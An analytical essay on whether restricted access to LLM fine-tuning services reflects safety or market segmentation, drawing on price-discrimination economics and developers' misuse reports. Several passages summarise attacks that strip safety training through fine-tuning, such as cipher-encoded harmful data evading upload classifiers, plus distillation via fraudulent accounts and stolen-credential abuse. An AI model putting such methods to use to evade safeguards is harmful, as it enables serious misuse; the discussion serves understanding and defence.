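# Tiered access to fine-tuning: safety measure or market segmentation?

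## What are fine-tuning access tiers, and what is the charge against them?

Fine-tuning trains an existing AI model further on a customer's own data, which changes how the model behaves. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sell fine-tuning as a service to businesses and programmers, but have often restricted who may buy it. An access tier is a group of customers who get a capability that others don't. Customers have qualified by spending a certain amount, proving who they are, applying with a stated purpose, having an account team at the provider or signing a large contract. Developers tend to say that such restrictions are for safety. Critics say they mostly sort customers by how much they spend.

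The procedure takes little effort. Under OpenAI's guide, the customer uploads a file of example prompts, each with the answer the model should give, then chooses a base model and starts a job that takes minutes or hours. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI reports improvements from 50 to 100. OpenAI's computers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make its answers more like the examples. The customer gets an identifier for sending requests to the customised model, but OpenAI keeps the weights. This is called self-serve fine-tuning when the customer does it alone, through a web page or programming interface, without negotiating a contract.

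Companies use the service to keep a model to a set format or tone, or to make a small, cheap model imitate a larger one on a narrow task. It can also raise a model's ability. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) cites a case in which training OpenAI's GPT-4o on expert demonstrations produced the best score at the time on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Exclusion from the tier can therefore put a customer at a real disadvantage.

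### Why fine-tuning worries developers

A developer has reason to worry more about fine-tuning than about ordinary use, because teaching a model a customer's style can also undo the training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. The safeguards then stay weakened for every later request the customer makes, whereas a trick that gets past an ordinary chatbot's safeguards may soon stop working.

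*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes one version of the attack, in which a customer fills the uploaded data with examples of the behaviour he wants. He controls only that data and cannot touch the weights or the training procedure. Providers check uploaded files with classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, and reject those with too much flagged content. In a cipher attack, the customer evades this check by writing the harmful examples in a code that the classifier cannot decipher.

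Adding layers of defence helps less than one might hope. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), one attack on GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface defeated four defences used together: data screening, added safety examples, a test of the finished model and a filter on its answers. The survey also covers experiments on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which a very small share of harmful examples mixed into harmless ones got past moderation and brought nearly every model close to the maximum harmfulness score.

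The simplest safety case for restricting access to fine-tuning is that screening does not catch every attack, so some vetting of customers is a sensible second safeguard. If screening were perfect, a developer would have no safety reason to ask who the customer was. This argument does not establish which customers should get access.

Vetting customers also has limits, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined models fine-tuned on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, so checking the customer's honesty would have made no difference. The researchers saw more encouraging signs with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They also found evidence in the training job's log of a safety evaluation on OpenAI's side, but could not tell how it worked.

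### Five kinds of gate

A usage tier requires the least from customers. They enter it automatically once their total payments and the time since their first payment pass set thresholds. The provider learns that a customer has a working means of payment, has spent a certain amount and has not lost its account, but not what the customer intends to train. An admission rule based on spending, contract type or account status is a commercial criterion.

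For an identity check, the customer submits documents such as a passport or a company's registration papers. The provider can then compare the customer's name with sanctions lists, ban the customer permanently or report them to the police. An identity check is a risk criterion, meaning a rule that measures something about misuse risk. Misuse risk here means the probability that a customer uses the model to cause serious harm, weighted by the size of the harm. The check measures this risk only partially, because someone who plans to cause harm can still pass with a real passport.

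An application goes further, since the customer has to state a purpose. In 2024, under Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud only for purposes they had selected in a registration form. They had to submit a new form for each new purpose, and Microsoft could require them to verify the information again. The stated purpose is a claim, which is useful to the provider if somebody checks it or later compares it with what the customer does.

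A managed customer has a dedicated account team assigned by the provider. The provider chooses which customers to manage, so there may be little a customer can do to qualify. Microsoft gives permission to switch off its content filters only to managed customers or those in an eligible programme, and presents its access rules as part of its commitment to responsible AI. The filters are a different product from fine-tuning, but access is restricted in the same kind of way. Managed status shows that the provider thought the account worth the staff time. It may also mean that someone there knows the customer's business.

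The last tier is the negotiated custom contract. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023, and later also offered custom models that customers build with OpenAI's experts and researchers. The customer needs a budget and a project large enough to justify the staff's attention. The provider's staff can see the data and discuss the customer's aim, so they learn more about likely misuse than they would from a passport or a form. The most expensive tier can therefore also give the provider the most information about risk, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle.

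Providers also combine access requirements. A Microsoft customer who wants the filters turned off must first have managed status and then get the request approved, so a single rule includes a commercial criterion and what may be a risk criterion.

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. As of December 2026, it accepts new training jobs only from organisations that have already used fine-tuning and kept using the resulting models, and it will stop accepting them on 6 January 2027. In May, a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed the models that could still be fine-tuned as variants of GPT-4.1 and, for reinforcement learning (training on graded answers), o4-mini, which was due to close later in the year. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January, including their fine-tuned versions. Sawers (2026) reported in *OpenAI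 is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that, as of May, enterprise customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through the Vertex AI cloud service and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but he did not specify versions. No tier applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to train.

### Three versions of the charge

The strong version of the charge is that safety is a pretext. On this view, the developer wants to earn more from big customers or keep rivals out, and would keep the restrictions even if the danger disappeared. One suspected aim is price discrimination, meaning price differences that do not match differences in the cost of serving customers. The middle version is that the criteria for access are commercial, whatever the developer intended. The weak version is that the tiers exclude small customers, such as startups and independent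 researchers.

These claims about motive, criterion and effect require different evidence. Establishing motive would require internal correspondence, or a record of whether and how the developer changed the access restrictions as the danger grew or shrank. The published text of a rule is often enough to establish the criterion. Measuring the effect requires counting applicants and refusals by customer size, and estimating how many customers never applied.

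Most of the published criticism concerns restricted models in 2026 rather than fine-tuning. The main case is Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some unnamed analysts saw such limited releases as more about marketing and hype than purely about safety. The writer and AI critic Gary Marcus expressed a similar view in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describing a routine of "scare, hype, release" that he says has run for seven years. This pattern is consistent with safety being a pretext, but it is equally consistent with a developer releasing a dangerous model only after defenders have repaired their software, so the pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

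There is a decent case against the charge. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that selling the model openly would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all important software. He also argued that if Anthropic had been bluffing about the danger, it would have been found out quickly, because the largest technology and security firms were working with the model. He admits that he is taking Anthropic's word for all of this, though the cooperation of firms able to check is better evidence than its word alone. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* likewise accepts that the danger justified a cautious release. These arguments support restricting access in some way, but a developer facing a real danger could still choose its customers by revenue.

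Restricted access can also have explanations other than safety and money. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported in June that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the US administration. The administration had requested this, and OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, so the developer's own motive explains little in that case. Another possible explanation is a shortage of computing capacity. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes how cloud companies must decide how much capacity to allocate to customers and which customers get it; Microsoft favoured its own software over some outside demand because the margins were better. A developer short of capacity might limit its customers without considering safety or planning to charge different prices.

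Several observers think the motives are mixed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* presents selective access as a way both to keep hacking tools from criminals and to earn money from the tools, while both companies were considering a stock-market listing. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against monopoly, was speaking about legislation when he said that many of the safety views are sincerely held but that commercial considerations are a major factor. If the motives are mixed, the strong version of the charge is hard to prove, because it requires safety to be a cover rather than one reason among several.

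Complaints about fine-tuning itself are milder. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI was closing the service to save money, but did not accuse it of using safety as a pretext. Sawers quotes OpenAI telling customers that newer models follow instructions better, prompting has become cheaper and faster, and fewer uses require fine-tuning. A critic may doubt that explanation, but it cannot be a safety pretext because it does not appeal to safety.

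### Why evidence for one version does not establish another

A developer might allow fine-tuning only after an outside audit of the customer's security. This criterion concerns misuse, and the motive may be wholly sincere, but a three-person startup cannot afford the audit. The rule puts small customers at a disadvantage, but that does not make its criterion commercial. If the developer instead required fifty dollars of past spending, the criterion would plainly be commercial, yet it would exclude almost no business of any size.

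A developer's motive can likewise differ from the kind of criterion it uses. A developer with few reviewers might admit only managed customers because its account staff already know them, which is a commercial criterion adopted for a safety reason. Another might check identities mainly to keep competitors away, and its passport check would look the same as one done for safety. *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), from the Spanish technology site Xataka, gives reason to take this second possibility seriously. It describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI attributed partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, a rival developer, and concludes that restricted access also protects competitive advantage. It adds that outsiders cannot audit the criteria companies use to choose who gets the newest models. Even the middle version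 of the charge therefore remains open wherever the rule is unpublished.

In *Managed customers*, Hussein (2025) wrote that his company had a sponsored account under Microsoft's programme for startups. It applied to remove the content filter on Microsoft's cloud because the model took 50 seconds on average to begin an answer. Microsoft's rejection consisted of the word "Unmanaged", although he believed that he had a customer manager. The reply is good evidence about the criterion, since it cites account status and nothing about his purpose or safeguards. But this is one case, so it doesn't show how often startups are refused. It also doesn't reveal Microsoft's motive, since the same reply could have come from a company that wanted only revenue or from one that trusted only customers its own staff had met.

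## How would a purely commercial tier look?

A developer that cared only about revenue would try to learn how much each customer was willing to pay and set its access rules accordingly. Economists have studied this practice for about a century, mostly as price discrimination. Their work lets us predict fairly precisely what such a tier would look like and whom it would keep out.

### What counts as price discrimination

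In everyday use, price discrimination means selling the same thing to different people at different prices. Varian's 1987 survey, *Price Discrimination*, gives two reasons to reject this definition. Different prices may only reflect different costs, such as delivery. Equal prices can also be discriminatory, as when a seller charges everyone the same delivered price although some customers live much further away. Varian prefers George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates if it sells similar goods at prices in different ratios to marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). Stigler's example is a book that sells for $15 in hard cover and $5 in paperback, when the binding costs too little to explain the gap.

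Prices have to be compared with costs here because a managed account takes staff time and a self-serve one takes very little. Suppose self-serve fine-tuning costs the developer $100 and sells for $200, while the managed version costs $1,000 and sells for $1,100. The $900 difference in price equals the difference in cost, so by that measure there is no price discrimination. Stigler's measure uses the ratio of price to cost, which is 2 for self-serve and 1.1 for managed, so it shows discrimination against the self-serve customer. Differences are more practical for software, since the ratio is undefined when serving a customer costs nothing. An outsider who sees only the price list can't make either comparison.

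Varian says a seller needs three things to price discriminate: some market power, a way to sort customers, and a way to stop customers who pay less from reselling to those who would pay more. A developer of a leading model probably has some market power, though open-weight models limit how far it can raise prices. Resale is difficult when the developer keeps the weights and gives customers only an identifier, though customers could still sell services built on the model. Sorting customers is harder, and an access tier is one way to do it.

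The usual classification of price discrimination comes from Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In first-degree discrimination, the seller charges the most the buyer would pay for each unit. Varian considers this rare, because sellers seldom know that amount and can't credibly refuse to keep bargaining after a buyer rejects an offer. He sees traces of it wherever people haggle, whether over aircraft or refrigerators. Individually negotiated deals, such as OpenAI's $10 million customisation contracts, give a seller the same opportunity. In second-degree discrimination, everyone gets the same list of offers and the price depends on what the customer picks, as with quantity discounts. In third-degree discrimination, the seller charges different prices to groups it can recognise, such as students or pensioners.

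A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare complains that these names are unhelpful, and the meaning of "second-degree" has also changed. According to the course notes *5.3 Price Discrimination*, Pigou used the term for a rough approximation of first-degree price discrimination with a limited number of set prices. Economists now use it for any menu of options from which customers choose for themselves.

Pigou's account of the railways shows how a rule can sort people by wealth without mentioning it. The companies could not classify passengers directly by wealth, so they relied on what he calls "indices or badges" of it. English and Belgian railways sold cheap workmen's tickets, and London shopkeepers similarly charged different prices to customers with good addresses. First-class fares exceeded ordinary fares by more than the cost of the extra comfort. Some railways even set rates by purpose, with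 building bricks, paving bricks and fire bricks in separate classes, a practice that the US Interstate Commerce Commission refused to recognise as valid. A form that asks fine-tuning customers about their purpose could therefore have a commercial use too. A bank that says it wants to train a model on fraud cases gives the developer information about both the risk of misuse and the bank's budget.

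### How customers sort themselves

A developer often can't tell from a sign-up page who would pay more. Mussa and Rosen analysed a seller with this problem, who knows how tastes vary across the market but can't tell buyers apart before the sale. The seller can offer a range of qualities at different prices, and buyers reveal their preferences by choosing among them. This practice is called versioning.

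Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, work through a case with 100 customers for a piece of information. Forty are impatient, and would pay $100 to have it immediately or $40 to have it late. The other sixty would pay $50 or $30. A seller with only the immediate version does best by charging everyone $50, which brings in $5,000. If it charged $100 for the immediate version and $30 for a delayed one, the impatient customers would buy the delayed version, because they would gain $10 by paying $30 for something worth $40 to them and nothing by paying $100 for something worth $100. The seller therefore has to cut the immediate price to $90 while keeping the delayed price at $30, which brings in $5,400. If it could recognise the impatient customers, for instance because they all worked at investment houses, it could sell everyone the immediate version, at $100 to them and $50 to the rest,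 and earn $7,000.

A menu like this has to meet two conditions for each type of customer. The customer must be willing to buy at all, and must prefer the version meant for him to the version meant for the other type. If v is what a version is worth to the customer and p is its price, the conditions are:

- v(own) − p(own) ≥ 0
- v(own) − p(own) ≥ v(other) − p(other)

With two types of customer, there are four inequalities. Varian shows that in the standard case only two of them limit the seller's prices. Low-value customers pay exactly what the cheap version is worth to them, and high-value customers pay the highest price that still keeps them from switching to the cheap version.

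### When it pays to withdraw the cheap version

In a hypothetical market for fine-tuning, serving a customer costs the developer nothing. Each of N startups values self-serve fine-tuning at $1,000 and a managed version at $1,200. Each of ten banks values the two versions at $6,000 and $20,000. The developer cannot tell startups and banks apart when they sign up.

If the developer sells both versions, it can charge at most $1,000 for self-serve, or the startups won't buy it. A bank would gain $5,000 by buying self-serve at that price. It will choose the managed version only if it gains at least as much, so the managed price cannot exceed $15,000. The startups won't buy the managed version at that price. Total revenue is $1,000N + $150,000.

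If the developer sells only the managed version, the banks have no cheaper option. The developer can then raise the price to $20,000, which brings revenue to $200,000.

| Number of startups | Revenue with both versions | Revenue with managed only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| 50 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 100 | $250,000 | $200,000 |

With fewer than 50 startups, the developer makes more money by withdrawing the cheap self-serve version, even without a safety motive. With 30 startups, for example, that version brings in $30,000, all of it profit, but offering it reduces what the banks pay by $50,000.

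*When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* gives a general rule for products that cost the same to supply at any quality. A cheaper version is worth adding if it would reach a larger share of the market on its own than the better version would on its own. The rule gives the same turning point here. With fewer than 50 startups, a developer selling only self-serve would charge $6,000 and sell to the banks, who are also the only buyers of the managed version at $20,000. With more than 50, it would charge $1,000 and sell to everyone.

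The example shows that a developer could have this motive, but it isn't evidence that any developer does, and different numbers would change the result. With more than 690 startups, for instance, the developer would earn most by selling the managed version to everybody at $1,200. The example produces this odd result because it assumes that serving customers costs nothing, even though the managed version depends on staff time.

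When self-serve disappears in the example, each bank pays $5,000 more. The startups lose nothing, contrary to what a critic would expect, because they were paying exactly what self-serve was worth to them. Real startups would differ in how much they valued the service, and most would lose too because they had been paying less than it was worth to them.

Strictly speaking, a developer that has withdrawn the cheap version is no longer price discriminating, because it sells one product at one price. The exclusion still comes from the same profit calculation, and Varian notes that the most profitable price schedule can leave some types of customer unserved. But a critic who calls a rule price discrimination should be able to show a difference in price. If everyone admitted to a tier pays the same rates, the critic can fairly object to exclusion, but not call it price discrimination.

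A spending threshold is slightly different. It resembles a two-part tariff, in which customers pay a fixed charge for entry and a further charge for use, as at an amusement park that charges for admission and for each ride. The resemblance is loose because the money customers spend to reach the threshold also buys them ordinary use of the model. Varian finds that a profit-maximising seller with a two-part tariff always admits fewer customers than would be best for customers and seller combined.

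### Making the cheap version worse

A developer that wants to protect its managed price can degrade the self-serve version, which is gentler than withdrawing it. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) discusses manufacturers who intentionally damage part of their output to price discriminate. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of Sharp, which offered DVD players with two sets of features and created the lesser version by hiding a control.

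Suppose the developer removes something from self-serve fine-tuning that banks need and startups hardly miss. Self-serve is now worth $2,000 to a bank and $900 to a startup. The developer can charge $900 for it and $18,900 for the managed version, so revenue is $900N + $189,000. With 13 or more startups, that is more than the developer would earn from selling only the managed version. Each bank also pays $1,100 less than it would if the developer had withdrawn self-serve entirely. Deneckere and McAfee make the same general point that damaging some of the goods can benefit some people without making anyone worse off.

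The damage has to lower the product's value by a larger proportion for the customers who pay most. McAfee proves that a damaged version is unprofitable if it is worth the same proportion of the full product's value to every buyer. In the original example, self-serve is worth 83% of the managed version to a startup but only 30% to a bank. If startups valued the managed version at $3,333, self-serve would be worth 30% of it to them too, and selling two versions would never earn more than selling one, however many startups there were.

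So a developer interested only in revenue would often rather sell a limited self-serve version than none. It would earn even more if it could identify the banks, bar them from self-serve and charge them $20,000 each, while still collecting $1,000 from every startup. The tier would then work like a student discount, excluding large customers rather than small ones.

This is a problem for the view that tiers which exclude startups are price discrimination. Price discrimination can explain the exclusion if the developer cannot identify its large customers or stop them from buying the cheap version through a subsidiary or an employee's account. It is a weaker explanation if the developer already checks company registration papers.

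### Commercial reasons that are not price discrimination

A developer can also have commercial reasons to restrict fine-tuning other than charging some customers more. One is a shortage of computing capacity, which forces it to turn some work away or raise its prices. If it turns work away, it will favour the customers who bring in the most revenue per hour of computing. These may not be its biggest customers, because a startup that pays the list price for a short training job may bring in more per hour than a bank with a large discount. The customers left out should mainly be those with heavy, low-margin jobs, and they should get access once new capacity arrives. Small customers would suffer more if each customised model took up hardware even when idle, because a model with little traffic would then earn little for the space it occupied.

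Support costs, by contrast, arise for each customer and may have little to do with how much that customer spends. If every startup in the example needed $500 of an engineer's time, the developer would need more than 100 startups, instead of 50, before self-serve was worth keeping. At $1,000 of support per startup, it would never be worth keeping. Support costs therefore exclude mostly small customers, but the developer would have no reason to refuse a small customer who needed no help or paid for it separately. A support fee equal to the cost of the support would not be price discrimination, because the difference in price would match the difference in cost.

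Weak demand is a reason to close a service altogether. If fine-tuning costs more to run than it brings in, the developer has little reason to keep it open for one class of new customers and not another. It may let existing users continue for a while, as OpenAI is doing, but it then excludes newcomers of every size. The bank example overlaps somewhat with this case, since having fewer than 50 startups is a kind of weak demand, but the developer there closes a profitable service because that service holds down the price of another one.

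A developer may also want to keep out customers who would use its model to train a rival. It would then select by line of business, refusing AI companies and firms that might be acting for them, however much they spent, but accepting a small accountancy practice. The campaign Xataka described to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models suggests that the worry is real. It is probably a better reason to restrict a whole model than to restrict fine-tuning, since someone copying a model mainly needs its answers, which ordinary customers already get. It would matter more for fine-tuning if further training could make a model reveal reasoning that its developer normally hides. Of all the commercial motives, this one fits a spending threshold worst, because rival developers tend to have plenty of money.

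### What a commercial tier and a safety gate have in common

Either kind of rule would favor large, established companies. A developer seeking revenue wants their contracts, and a cautious developer may also end up favoring them because the cost of vetting doesn't shrink much with the size of the customer. A $2,000 background check is a tenth of a $20,000 contract but twice the value of a $1,000 one, so a developer that insisted on the check out of real concern for safety could still find startups not worth admitting.

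A developer that tiers access purely for profit would ask who the customer is and what the model is for, as a safety-motivated developer would, but would use the answers to estimate the customer's budget rather than the danger. Neither would allow customers to pass their access on, because resale would undermine the price difference and let someone who had failed the vetting use the model through someone who had passed.

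Customers outside the tier would probably get a weaker product whether the developer's motive was safety or profit. A developer worried about misuse might leave out fine-tuning or keep the content filters on. One protecting its managed price might do the same, if large customers minded the loss more than small ones did. Even if a developer spent money to make its own product less capable, that would be consistent with either motive.

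A commercial tier and a safety tier would also respond alike to competition. Once another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, customers can fine-tune that one instead, so the first developer loses much of its power to set prices. Restricting access also does little to protect the public, because an attacker can download the other model. The developer might therefore open up fine-tuning for either reason or both. Telling which would require a case where the customers who bring in the most revenue are not the ones who pose the least risk.

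## Can spending or a contract say anything about misuse risk?

The customers who spend the most may also be the least likely to misuse a model. If so, a developer could reduce misuse by choosing customers by spending or contract type, even without asking what they wanted to train. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how abusers get their accounts and how much money they have.

### The safety case for commercial criteria

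An abuser who opens accounts for free loses almost nothing when the developer closes one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware author who signed up to ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then opened another. If a developer required $50 of past spending per account, a hundred such accounts would cost $5,000. An abuser who wanted the ordinary use that this money buys would lose less.

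A usage tier also imposes a wait that extra spending doesn't shorten. During the wait, the developer can watch what the account does, and the owner of a stolen card has a chance to notice the charge. A patient abuser can open accounts well in advance, but has to keep them in good standing until they qualify.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If each had cost fifty dollars to open, the total would have been $570 million, so most of them would presumably never have existed. But not all of these accounts belonged to dangerous users, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, and it overturned about 42,000 bans on appeal in the same period.

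Billing records can also help a developer trace customers. A card or bank account is usually tied to a name, and one card used for many user accounts suggests that they are connected. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, shared payment methods were one sign of coordination between the accounts. Anthropic relied mostly on technical data, such as network addresses, to identify the company behind each campaign, so the billing records probably weren't decisive.

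A contract gives the developer a named party to sue, often one with enough assets to pay damages. It can also include terms that would be hard to enforce against an anonymous user, such as a right to inspect the training data or a penalty for letting outsiders use the model. A customer that has signed such terms has a reason to supervise its staff.

The account team for a managed customer may already know the customer's business, so it could also notice an odd request. For example, the team would probably ask why a bank wanted help training a model on chemistry texts.

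That knowledge is only useful if the staff act on it, and an account manager whose job is to increase sales has a reason not to ask awkward questions.

An established firm also has more to lose from misusing a model than an anonymous user does, because it risks its reputation and its other contracts rather than just a throwaway account. Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns offers some support for favouring such firms. People setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the routes for education, security research and startups, which serve many of the customers a high spending threshold would exclude.

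This is probably the best published evidence for a commercial criterion, but it's thin. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts of each kind were fraudulent or legitimate, so the routes may simply have been popular. They may also have attracted fraud because their checks were weak. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification on those routes, and it doesn't mention a spending requirement.

### How much difference a rule could make

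A commercial criterion lowers the malicious share of customers only if it admits a smaller percentage of malicious applicants than of legitimate ones. Suppose that 100,000 customers apply for fine-tuning and 100 of them are malicious. If a spending rule admits 20% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the malicious ones, it admits 19,980 legitimate customers and 5 malicious ones. The malicious share falls from 0.1% of applicants to about 0.025% of those admitted.

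The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious applicants who pass a rule divided by the share of legitimate applicants who pass it. Here it is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. It shows how the rule changes the odds that a customer is malicious:

odds among those admitted = odds among applicants × likelihood ratio

The odds that an applicant is malicious are 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of 0.25 gives 1 to 3,996, which matches the 5 malicious and 19,980 legitimate customers admitted. The admitted group is safer than the applicants if the ratio is below 1, and equally risky if it is 1.

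Although the spending rule does well by this measure, it refuses 79,920 legitimate applicants to stop 95 malicious ones, or about 841 for each malicious applicant stopped. A review of identity and purpose that admitted 90% of legitimate applicants and the same 5% of malicious ones would refuse about 105. Any rule will refuse mostly legitimate people when malicious applicants are this rare, but the spending rule refuses eight times as many for the same protection.

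But reviews cost money, and a spending rule costs almost nothing to run. Suppose each legitimate customer would gain $1,000 from the service. The spending rule excludes 69,930 more of them than the review does, so about $70 million more in value is lost, or roughly $700 per application. The review is therefore the better choice overall if it costs less than $700. If it costs $2,000, as assumed earlier for a background check, the spending rule is better, and a developer could adopt it in good faith.

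All this depends on the assumption that only 5% of malicious applicants pass. If they can pay as readily as anyone else, 20 of the 100 get in, the ratio is 1, and meeting the threshold is no evidence about risk. The number of malicious customers still falls from 100 to 20, but only because the developer is serving a fifth as many people, and picking the same number of applicants at random would have the same effect on average.

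The ratio can be 1 even when the rule stops most abusers. Suppose that 80 of the 100 malicious applicants are casual and would never pay, while the other 20 are determined and all pay. The rule stops every casual abuser, but 20% of malicious applicants still pass, the same share as among legitimate applicants. If determined abusers do more harm than casual ones, the average admitted customer carries more misuse risk than the average applicant.

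### What developers have published about abusers

No developer appears to have published misuse rates by tier, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the likelihood ratio for a real spending rule. The calculation requires the share of malicious applicants who met the spending threshold and the share of legitimate applicants who did. Developers' threat reports, which describe banned abusers, give only hints about the first share.

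OpenAI's October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It describes the people behind them by language, apparent location and behaviour, which an investigator would need but which are little help in assessing a spending rule. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) sometimes gives the type of account. For example, a romance scam that probably operated from Cambodia involved a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. OpenAI doesn't say how much that customer had spent.

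The most systematic data come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The score, from 0 to 100, combined the abuser's apparent intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential damage. About 80% of the abusers had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Those who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

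The finding is suggestive, although it concerns an interface rather than a tier. Anthropic offered Claude Code mainly to paying users in that period, so most of these abusers had probably paid something or used the account of someone who had. But legitimate users of Claude Code had generally paid too, so the finding doesn't give a likelihood ratio.

The sample may also make abusers look more willing to pay than they are. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify the techniques. Someone who abandons an account after one conversation leaves little to classify, so persistent abusers are probably overrepresented. They are also the most likely to meet a spending threshold.

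The same study gives a reason to take casual abusers seriously. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, so less skilled abusers weren't reliably less dangerous. Similarly, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in cases from December 2025 to August 2026, individual operators ran campaigns against multiple victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. A rule that stops only amateurs may therefore prevent more harm than it would have before. However, skill and money are different, and neither source compares rich abusers with poor ones.

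### Abusers who can pay

Some abusers could easily meet a spending threshold of fifty or even a thousand dollars. OpenAI banned a user who had asked ChatGPT to edit plans for covert political campaigns in Africa on behalf of Rybar, a Russian network active on Telegram and X. The most ambitious plan had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Another user, whom OpenAI connected with Chinese law enforcement, described an influence effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Messages from the Cambodian scammers suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify that.

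Anthropic likewise lists suspected state-sponsored groups and commercial spyware vendors among the abusers it found. It warns that its cases are notable rather than typical. These reports are good evidence that well-funded abusers exist, but they don't show what share of abusers are well funded, and the likelihood ratio depends on that share.

A large operation can spread its activity across many accounts, as the distillation campaigns did. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges across the 24,000 or so accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

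A spending threshold might hinder such an operation a little, because it would have to spend enough on each account to qualify. It could concentrate its spending on fewer accounts, but each would then be busier and perhaps easier to notice, which is a modest point in favour of the threshold. The cost would matter less, since the operation was buying a great deal of use anyway.

It is debatable whether these companies count as malicious applicants. Anthropic argues that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could end up in cyber or surveillance operations. But developers also have a commercial reason to keep rivals out. Just Security reports that three American developers disclosed such extraction in February 2026, and that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

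The campaigns also complicate the argument that established firms have more to lose. The three companies that Anthropic accused are well-known AI developers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The operators posed as Americans on social media and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills.

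But none of these firms appears to have misused a model openly under its own name. The alleged distillers used fraudulent accounts, and the technology company's staff hid their location. This is consistent with the idea that a firm behaves better when the developer knows who it is. If so, the protection comes from knowing the firm's identity, which a spending threshold doesn't establish. A negotiated contract establishes identity more reliably, if the developer checks that the signatory is real and isn't acting for somebody else.

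### Stolen and purchased accounts

Some abusers use legitimate customers' accounts instead of applying for access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139. Members found publicly exposed customer credentials and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. They altered what the services would do and resold access to people who made sexual images, including some of celebrities without their consent. The credentials came from American companies, according to the *Storm-2139* entry in Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups.

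The case involved image generation rather than fine-tuning, but a rule based on spending or contracts has the same weakness in both. The customers whose credentials the group used were real businesses, and such a rule could have admitted all of them. Checking their passports or company papers wouldn't have helped either, though asking how well they protected their credentials might have.

The Storm-2139 case also shows that some abusers will pay for access. Microsoft found that the group's resellers often offered different levels of service at different prices. Their customers had no contract with Microsoft and would have failed any identity check.

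Microsoft had legal recourse even without a contract with the abusers. A court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) brought claims that included racketeering, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) and tortious interference, which don't require the defendants to have signed anything. A contract would make it easier to act against a customer who broke its terms, but a developer can take some abusers to court without one.

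Anthropic describes a similar theft in its 2026 cases. Criminals who had broken into several companies stole credentials for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Thieves probably prefer accounts with high limits and broad permissions, which would make customers in the top commercial tier the most attractive targets. That could push the likelihood ratio above 1 for this kind of abuse, although nobody has published figures that would show it.

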